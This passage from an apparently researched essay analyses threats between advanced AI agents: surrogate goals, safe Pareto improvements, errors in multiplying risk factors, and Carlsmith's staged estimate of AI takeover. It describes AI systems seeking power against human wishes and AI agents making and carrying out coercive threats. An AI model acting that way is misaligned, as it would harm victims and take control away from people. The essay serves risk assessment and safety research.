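This would work very well in place of executed threats if the parties could afford the payments and nobody could break the contract. The outsider must also have no influence over the game, or it could gain by provoking clashes. These conditions would be hard to meet in a dispute between the only two major powers, since there may be no outsider able to hold them to the contract.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes how agents could build a fallback into their programs without using tokens. The programs change the default result only if it would be wasteful.

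Agents may still disagree about which improvement to use. In 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine actions per player, Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that letting players pay each other made token-based improvements much more common and more valuable. It also tended to make choosing among those improvements harder, because payments can move the gains from one side to the other. DiGiovanni still considers safe Pareto improvements unusually robust, because agents don't have to agree on what is fair in the original dispute. Two agents with incompatible ideas of fairness could both prefer any of several harmless substitutes to war.

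### Deflecting threats at the cost of bargaining power

A surrogate goal works only if the threatener finds it at least as good a target as the original goal. The agent can't be sure of this when the threatener has private information, for instance about how outsiders would react to each kind of harm. In Baumann's 2019 model of private information, the threatener's payoff from carrying out a threat is θO for the original goal and θS for the surrogate. The threatener knows both numbers and threatens the surrogate if θS is larger.

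If p is the chance that the threatener goes ahead, the surrogate goal saves the target an average of

p × T × P(θS > θO)

The agent can deflect more threats by choosing a surrogate that is cheaper or safer to attack. But a threatener that loses less by going ahead can demand more. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the average extra payment is

α × E[max(θS − θO, 0)] / 2

where α is between 0 and 1 and represents how credible the threat is.

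In Baumann's example, θO and θS follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. The mean of θO is 0 and the mean of θS is μ, so a higher μ makes the surrogate more attractive. The table adds three invented values: a loss of 100 units to the target if a threat against the original goal is carried out, a 2 percent chance of execution, and an α of 1.

| μ | Threats deflected | Harm avoided | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
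|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 24% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 76% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 92% | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 98% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Of these options, the target does best with μ at 1, which leaves about a quarter of threats aimed at the original goal. Someone concerned only with suffering would prefer a higher μ, because the bargaining loss is a transfer of resources. Since the target bears that loss, it may deflect fewer threats than would be best for the potential victims.

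If the threatened harm is only 10 units, the target loses more than it gains by adopting any surrogate goal that deflects at least 1 percent of threats. Baumann accepts that surrogate goals may not be worthwhile in some cases, but notes that they could still be worthwhile when the harm is very large. Those cases also contribute most to expected suffering.

The model keeps p fixed, although a threatener would presumably go ahead more often if doing so took fewer resources. Suppose that a surrogate goal deflects 76 percent of threats but doubles the execution rate from 2 to 4 percent. Just under 1 percent of threats would harm the original goal, so the surrogate would still halve the damage. If this saving in resources also doubled the number of threats, nearly all of the benefit would disappear.

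*Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann 2019) considers a threatener that is unsure how vulnerable each goal is. Vulnerability here covers how much the target cares about the goal, how many resources an attack on it would take, and how outsiders would react. A threatener that dislikes risk may prefer to attack a familiar goal rather than an unfamiliar one that is more vulnerable on average.

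Suppose that the original goal has a known vulnerability of 1, while the threatener's estimate for the surrogate follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm is normally distributed. If x is the vulnerability of the goal it threatens, these are the average vulnerabilities the surrogate must exceed to be the better target:

| Threatener's utility | Uncertain by a factor of about 2.7 | Uncertain by a factor of about 7.4 |
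|---|---|---|
| x (neutral about risk) | 1 | 1 |
| √x | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 1 − 1/x (very averse to a weak target) | 2.7 | 55 |

The factors correspond to one standard deviation in either direction. In the worst case, the agent would have to make itself 55 times as vulnerable on average to attract the threat, which could be ruinous. If the threatener is risk-neutral, an arbitrarily small concession is enough. Baumann doesn't know whether real threateners would resemble the difficult cases. Better information would help in all of them, and agents that can inspect each other's goals might not need a large concession.

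### Would threateners believe it?

A threatener won't target a surrogate goal instead of an agent's original goals unless it believes the agent has the surrogate goal, and an agent's behaviour normally provides little evidence of this. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that observers learn what agents value by watching what they do. An agent that often avoids danger, for example, clearly wants to survive. But an agent with a well-designed surrogate goal devotes no resources to it when there is no threat, because it could use them for its other goals.

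The agent could show that it has the surrogate goal by devoting a small amount of resources to it, or its developers could make its goals visible to everyone. Visible goals would be much better, but they require the same ability to verify an AI system's workings that would help agents avoid misjudgements and clashes. Surrogate goals may therefore be most reliable where executed threats are already rare. They would still be valuable there if an agent could verify a rival's goals but not its commitments.

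If the threatener doesn't believe in the surrogate goal, it will threaten the original one, and the agent can respond as it would have without the surrogate, so adopting one does little harm. This argument is weaker if the agent has promised to resist threats against its original goal. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a promise because a threatener that finds both targets equally good has no reason to choose the harmless one. But if the threatener never notices the surrogate goal, the promise could lead the agent to refuse, and the threatener to carry out threats it otherwise wouldn't have.

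The agent's owner, Bob, may also undermine the arrangement. Once he knows that the threats are harmless to him, he has a reason to make his agent refuse them more often. Alice would then go back to threatening his business. To prevent this, Bob could fix the agent's policy before adding the surrogate goal, or pay a negotiator according to how well she protects the surrogate. He would have to show that he hadn't secretly told the negotiator to be tougher.

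Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would have reason to change its goals again. Once it cares about platinum spheres, it will want to protect them by adopting another surrogate goal, or it may delete the first. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals. Or it might not need to change its goals at all, if it follows a policy of taking threats against the surrogate seriously because doing so serves its original values. This answers the objection in principle, but a commitment never to change one's goals could be dangerous if the agent later discovers a mistake in them.

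A spiteful threatener is harder to divert to a surrogate goal, such as preventing money from being burned. Because it wants its target to suffer, it will threaten the target's original goal unless threatening the surrogate offers a large enough advantage in some other respect.

Several agents may also care about the same victims. In one of Baumann's examples, Alice and her relatives all want her to live but choose unrelated surrogate goals. Threatening Alice's life can then pressure the whole family, whereas threatening a surrogate goal pressures only the person who holds it. The family could agree on a shared surrogate, but a relative might prefer a different one to avoid giving in to threats aimed at the others. For AI systems that care about suffering anywhere, the group that has to coordinate could include every altruistic agent.

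## What goes wrong when the factors are multiplied

Picking one value from the range for each of the five factors in the chain and multiplying them could give a total that is ten or more times too high or too low, even if every value was reasonable.

### Factors that move together

Suppose an estimator thinks each of three factors is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.5, so each has an average of 0.255. If the factors are independent, their average product is 0.255³, or about 0.017. If all three always have the same value, the average product is (0.01³ + 0.5³) / 2, or about 0.063, nearly four times as large.

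If the factors are the probabilities of three successive steps, multiplying them gives the right answer in both cases, as long as each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. In the second case, the first step has a 25.5 percent chance. If it happens, the factors are almost certainly high, because the step is 50 times as likely when they are high as when they are low. The second step then has a 49 percent chance and the third a 50 percent chance, so the chance of all three is 0.255 × 0.49 × 0.50, or about 0.063. An estimator who uses 25.5 percent for all three steps has not updated the later probabilities on the earlier steps.

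Several of the five factors share causes. A malicious AI system would probably make more threats, back down less often and choose more painful methods. If star systems are easy to defend, a division of power is more likely to last, and a threatener can carry out a threat for longer without anyone stopping it. Because of both causes, multiplying the average values of the factors underestimates the expected suffering.

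The ability to make binding commitments is a harder case. Clifton considers the inability to commit to a settlement one of the two most plausible reasons for rational agents to go to war, so being better able to commit should prevent some conflicts. But he also warns that a better understanding of commitment could make threats more likely and more effective. Human law provides some protection, because it doesn't usually let a threatener make his threat credible by asking to be locked up if he fails to carry it out. AI systems might have no such restriction. The Center on Long-Term Risk now wants to advance cooperative commitments ahead of other kinds, because of the risk that agents will commit to incompatible demands.

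These invented figures show how the effect on the total could go either way:

| Kind of future | Threats | Execution rate | Executed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak commitments | 2 | 10% | 0.2 |
| Strong commitments, targets usually yield | 20 | 1% | 0.2 |
| Strong commitments, demands often clash | 20 | 30% | 6 |

If the first two futures are equally likely, the averages are 11 threats and an execution rate of 5.5 percent. Multiplying them gives about 0.6 executed threats, but the correct figure is 0.2. If the first and third are equally likely, multiplying the averages gives 2.2 executed threats, but the correct figure is 3.1. An estimator who knows that the factors are related, but not how, can't tell whether her total is too high or too low.

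Transparency causes the same difficulty, because agents who can see each other's commitments may make more of them but clash less often. As Clifton points out, a country that watches its rival closely will probably notice if the rival starts building a doomsday device.

The simplest remedy is to work through the whole chain separately for each kind of future, then average the totals. A more elaborate one is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, rate such networks above fault trees for rigour and handling uncertainty, but add that the modeller's starting assumptions can dominate the results when evidence is sparse. The networks also need many more inputs. Five yes-or-no events require five probabilities if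 they are independent, but 31 if each depends on all the earlier ones. Nobody has good evidence for even five probabilities here, so working through a few separate scenarios is probably the best an estimator can do.

### Averages and typical values

When the three factors in the first example are independent, there are eight equally likely combinations of high and low values:

| Factors at 0.5 | Chance | Product | Share of the average |
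|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 in 8 | 0.125 | 94% |
| Two | 3 in 8 | 0.0025 | 6% |
| One | 3 in 8 | 0.00005 | 0.1% |
| None | 1 in 8 | 0.000001 | Almost zero |

The average is about 0.017, although seven of the eight combinations give 0.0025 or less. The geometric mean is a better guide to a typical result. For two equally likely values, it is the square root of their product, which is about 0.071 for each factor. Multiplying the three geometric means gives about 0.00035, or about 1/47 of the average.

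Calculating expected suffering requires the average, because every possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. If all three steps together would cause 1 billion units of suffering, the expected suffering is about 17 million units, but using the typical value gives only 350,000. Someone who used the typical value and could prevent either this risk or a certain harm of 5 million units would prevent the certain harm, even though the risk has the larger expected harm.

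The gap grows with the number of uncertain factors. If an estimator is 90 percent sure that each of five independent factors is within a factor of ten of her middle estimate, and her uncertainty about each is lognormal, the average product is about 130 times the product of her middle estimates. The top 1 percent of cases contributes nearly 80 percent of that average. These figures are too high for factors with an upper limit, since no probability exceeds 100 percent and nobody can spend more resources than exist. But an estimator should still think hardest about how large each factor could be, because whether a very small factor is one in a million or one in a billion hardly affects the average.

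Beard and colleagues warn about a related mistake, multiplying the ends of the ranges. In the example with five factors, the lowest and highest products would differ by a factor of 10 billion. But five independent factors are unlikely to be near the same end of their ranges at once, so the 90 percent range for their product spans a factor of only about 30,000. It would span the full 10 billion if the factors always moved together.

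Multiplying the median answers of a group can also mislead. Suppose three experts estimate the chances of two steps as 90 and 10 percent, 10 and 90 percent, and 50 and 50 percent. The median for each step is 50 percent, which implies a 25 percent chance of both, but the answers of two of the three experts imply a 9 percent chance.

### Many threats at a low rate

Even with a low execution rate, at least one threat can be likely to be carried out if there are many threats. If each of 100 independent threats has a 1 percent chance of being carried out, the chance of at least one execution is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To keep that chance below 10 percent, the execution rate would have to be about 0.1 percent or lower.

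The chain multiplies a 1 percent rate by 100 threats, which gives an expected total of one threat carried out. This expected number doesn't determine the chance that any threat is carried out. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that agents carry out a tenth of their threats and a 90 percent chance that they never carry out any. The average rate is still 1 percent and the expected number is still one, but the chance of at least one threat being carried out is only about 10 percent, because all 100 threats depend on the same unknown fact about the agents. If any threats are carried out, there are about ten on average.

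Threats made by copies of one AI system, or by systems with similar training, would probably resemble this second case. Earlier threats can also affect later ones. Agents who see the first threat carried out might negotiate a ban on threats or retaliate. The chain can account for either response only if its execution rate is averaged over the whole sequence of threats, rather than taken from a single threat made in peacetime.

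### The trouble with many stages

The best-known attempt to estimate an AI risk in stages concerns a different danger, a takeover by AI systems that seek power against human wishes. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021), Joe Carlsmith asked how likely it was that all of the following would happen by 2070:

- People become able to build AI systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their strategic position.
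- There are strong incentives to build them.
- It is much harder to build safe ones than ones that look attractive but would seek power in harmful ways.
- Some of those in use do seek power in high-impact ways.
- This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
- The loss of power is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith estimated the probability of each stage given that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied these probabilities to get about 5 percent. He later raised his estimate to about 10 percent.

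One commenter objected that an estimate of 5 percent implies 95 percent confidence that no such catastrophe will occur, and suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy". On this view, almost any claim looks unlikely once it is split into enough stages. Six stages at 80 percent each multiply to 26 percent, while six at 95 percent multiply to 74 percent, so setting each probability a little too low makes the product much too low. The conclusion might also come true by a route that skips a stage.

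Carlsmith replied that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He had already added an appendix that restated the argument with fewer premises, and he doubted that scenarios outside his premises made up more than about half of the risk. He was also unsure of his numbers. When he tried low and high values for every stage, the total ranged from about 0.1 to 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent, depending partly on his mood.

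Other commenters disagreed about which way splitting a claim into stages biases the result. One argued that splitting makes the estimate too low when the stages share a cause, such as a determined effort that makes every stage more likely. Another replied that good forecasters often split up questions because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a war following a minor clash.

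Bates's survey of 42 people for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a forecasting contest, allows a rough comparison of multiplied and direct estimates. Respondents gave a probability for each stage in a version of Carlsmith's chain that assumed advanced AI would be invented, and also an overall probability of catastrophe from an AI system out of human control. Multiplying the average answers for the stages gave 18.7 percent, while the average direct answer was 23.2 percent. Among the 14 respondents who considered themselves at least marginally expert, the figures were 29.6 and 39.1 percent. The multiplied estimates were therefore about a fifth to a quarter lower, perhaps partly because people who gave a high probability for one stage also did so for others, which multiplying the group's averages ignores. The survey can't show which method is more accurate, but the difference is small compared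 with the disagreement among respondents.

Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each picking one respondent's answer at random for each stage. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6 percent, and about half were below 3 percent. He concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be under 3 percent, and said averages are misleading when people are this uncertain.

The average is still the right figure for a decision based on expected harm. Modellers who built an interactive version of Carlsmith's chain in the software Analytica found that as they made the six probabilities more uncertain, the median total fell from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the average barely changed. The apparent fall in risk also depends on whether the stages are worded as steps towards disaster or as safeguards against it. Suppose that survival requires three safeguards to work, and that each has either a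 50 or a 99 percent chance of working, with both equally likely. The average chance of survival is 41 percent, but the product of the geometric means is 35 percent, so using typical values instead of averages makes the risk look larger in this case.

Picking each stage from a different respondent also assumes that the stages are independent. Bates admits that his method is "incredibly brittle" to correlated inputs. But his point about typical values is useful to someone who wants to know whether most possible futures are fairly safe. They can't learn this from the average, because a few terrible futures can make it high.

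The five-factor chain is partly protected from the multiple-stage fallacy because one of its factors, the expected number of threats, can be above one. It is more exposed to missing routes, since it leaves out threats made by a single dominant power and threats made during a brief struggle. If those account for half of the expected suffering, the true total is twice the chain's estimate.

The argument that an executed threat is much less likely than extinction is more vulnerable. It multiplied four steps, each with a 50 percent chance, to get about 6 percent. But if a second powerful agent cares about the victims and another agent has threatened it, agents in that future probably expect threats to work and can commit to them. If the three later steps each had an 80 percent chance and the first stayed at 50 percent, the total would be 26 percent. One could equally argue that few targets would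 refuse a believable threat, which would lower the total.

### A sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time and records how much the total changes. The illustrative analysis below takes its middle values from the first worked example of the chain, which used invented numbers and gave 20 million Earth-years of suffering. The range for a multipolar outcome comes from published forecasts, and the range for the execution rate roughly covers both misjudgement and clashing commitments. The low value for resources is for a threatener that commits 2 percent of everything but stops after about two centuries, and the high value is for one that can never stop. The ranges for the number of threats and for suffering per unit of resource are guesses.

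| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Total at low (Earth-years) | Total at high (Earth-years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(multipolar outcome) | 20% | 40% | 80% | 10 million | 40 million |
| Serious threats, given that | 0.1 | 5 | 100 | 400,000 | 400 million |
| Execution rate | 0.1% | 2% | 30% | 1 million | 300 million |
| Share of all resources per executed threat | 0.00000004% | 0.5% | 2% | 1.6 | 80 million |
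| Suffering per 1% of all resources (Earth-years) | 10 million | 1 billion | 10 billion | 200,000 | 200 million |

The resources spent per executed threat change the total most, by a factor of 50 million, nearly all of which comes from how long a threatener keeps carrying out its threat. The number of threats and the suffering per unit of resource each change the total by a factor of 1,000, and the execution rate changes it by a factor of 300. The chance of a multipolar outcome has by far the most published forecasts, but it changes the total by a factor of only 4.

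Resources have such a large effect mainly because their low value is so far below the middle one. Moving upwards from the middle values, the number of threats matters most, since it can multiply the total by 20, compared with 15 for the execution rate and 4 for resources. Expected suffering therefore depends heavily on how likely an unstoppable punishment is, and hardly at all on how short the others would be. If there is a 1 percent chance that the threatener can never stop, and it otherwise stops after two centuries, it uses an average of 0.02 percent of all resources, which is 500,000 times the low value. Raising the chance to 10 percent raises the expected suffering tenfold.

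If the low, middle and high values of every factor are equally likely and the factors are independent, the average total is about 5.4 billion Earth-years, roughly 270 times the total from the middle values. Of the 243 combinations, the one with every factor high contributes 37 percent of the average. If the factors were always all low, all middle or all high, the average would be 160 billion Earth-years, 30 times the average for independent factors.

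The combination of high values may not be realistic, though. In a multipolar future, it would mean 30 executed threats that together use 60 percent of all resources. Threateners who calculate correctly spend less per threat made, on average, than they demand, so together they would have to demand more than 60 percent of all resources. Very destructive threats may also make agents more careful, since agents who know the stakes clash less often as their own losses from a clash rise. An estimator who combines a high number of threats with a high execution rate should probably lower the resources spent on each threat. Leaving out the all-high combination would reduce the average from 5.4 to about 3.4 billion Earth-years, still far above the 20 million from the middle values.

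The low values are also a problem, because the suffering per unit of resource could be close to zero if artificial minds can't suffer or if surrogate goals divert every threat to something harmless. A ratio can't describe a range that starts at zero. But replacing the table's low value with a one-in-three chance of exactly zero suffering would lower the average by less than 0.1 percent.

### Should anyone publish the numbers?

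Beard and colleagues argue that deciding which risks to work on, and weighing one against another, requires some quantification. Someone who ranks threats above other causes of suffering has already made a comparison, and written estimates let others see how. Carlsmith defends his own numbers in this way. Readers can dispute the estimate for a particular stage more easily than a phrase like "significant probability".

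Multiplying rough guesses can also create false confidence. Beard and colleagues describe scientists who used the same simple chain to estimate the risk that influenza research would cause a pandemic, and whose answers differed by a factor of more than 10 million. Those scientists at least had records of laboratory accidents. In the sensitivity analysis here, using averages instead of middle values changes the total by a factor of 270, even if everyone agrees on the inputs. A newspaper that reported either total would almost certainly leave out how it was reached. Taking the models too literally is also dangerous. Clifton notes the argument that naive use of idealised models of rationality did harm in some Cold War strategy.

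A qualitative ranking avoids false precision and is enough for some decisions. A researcher choosing what to study next may only need to know that the length of punishments is a bigger uncertainty than the number of powerful agents. But a ranking can't be multiplied, and words such as "low" hide large differences. If two people both call an execution rate low, one may mean 5 percent and the other 0.01 percent, and their totals would differ by a factor of 500.

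*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, for AI risks without historical data, assessors place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. The approach comes from industries such as nuclear power, where engineers trace how a series of failures could damage a reactor core. Engineers know far more about reactors than anyone knows about threats between advanced agents, so the bands for these threats would have to be very wide. Assessors would also have to state which factors they expect to be correlated.

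For executed threats, publishing a range for each factor would be better than publishing a single total. Other researchers could then replace the weakest inputs, and anyone quoting an expected value would have to choose how to combine the factors. A published total should include both the expected value and the probability that no threats are executed, because a reader who sees only one will probably misjudge the other.
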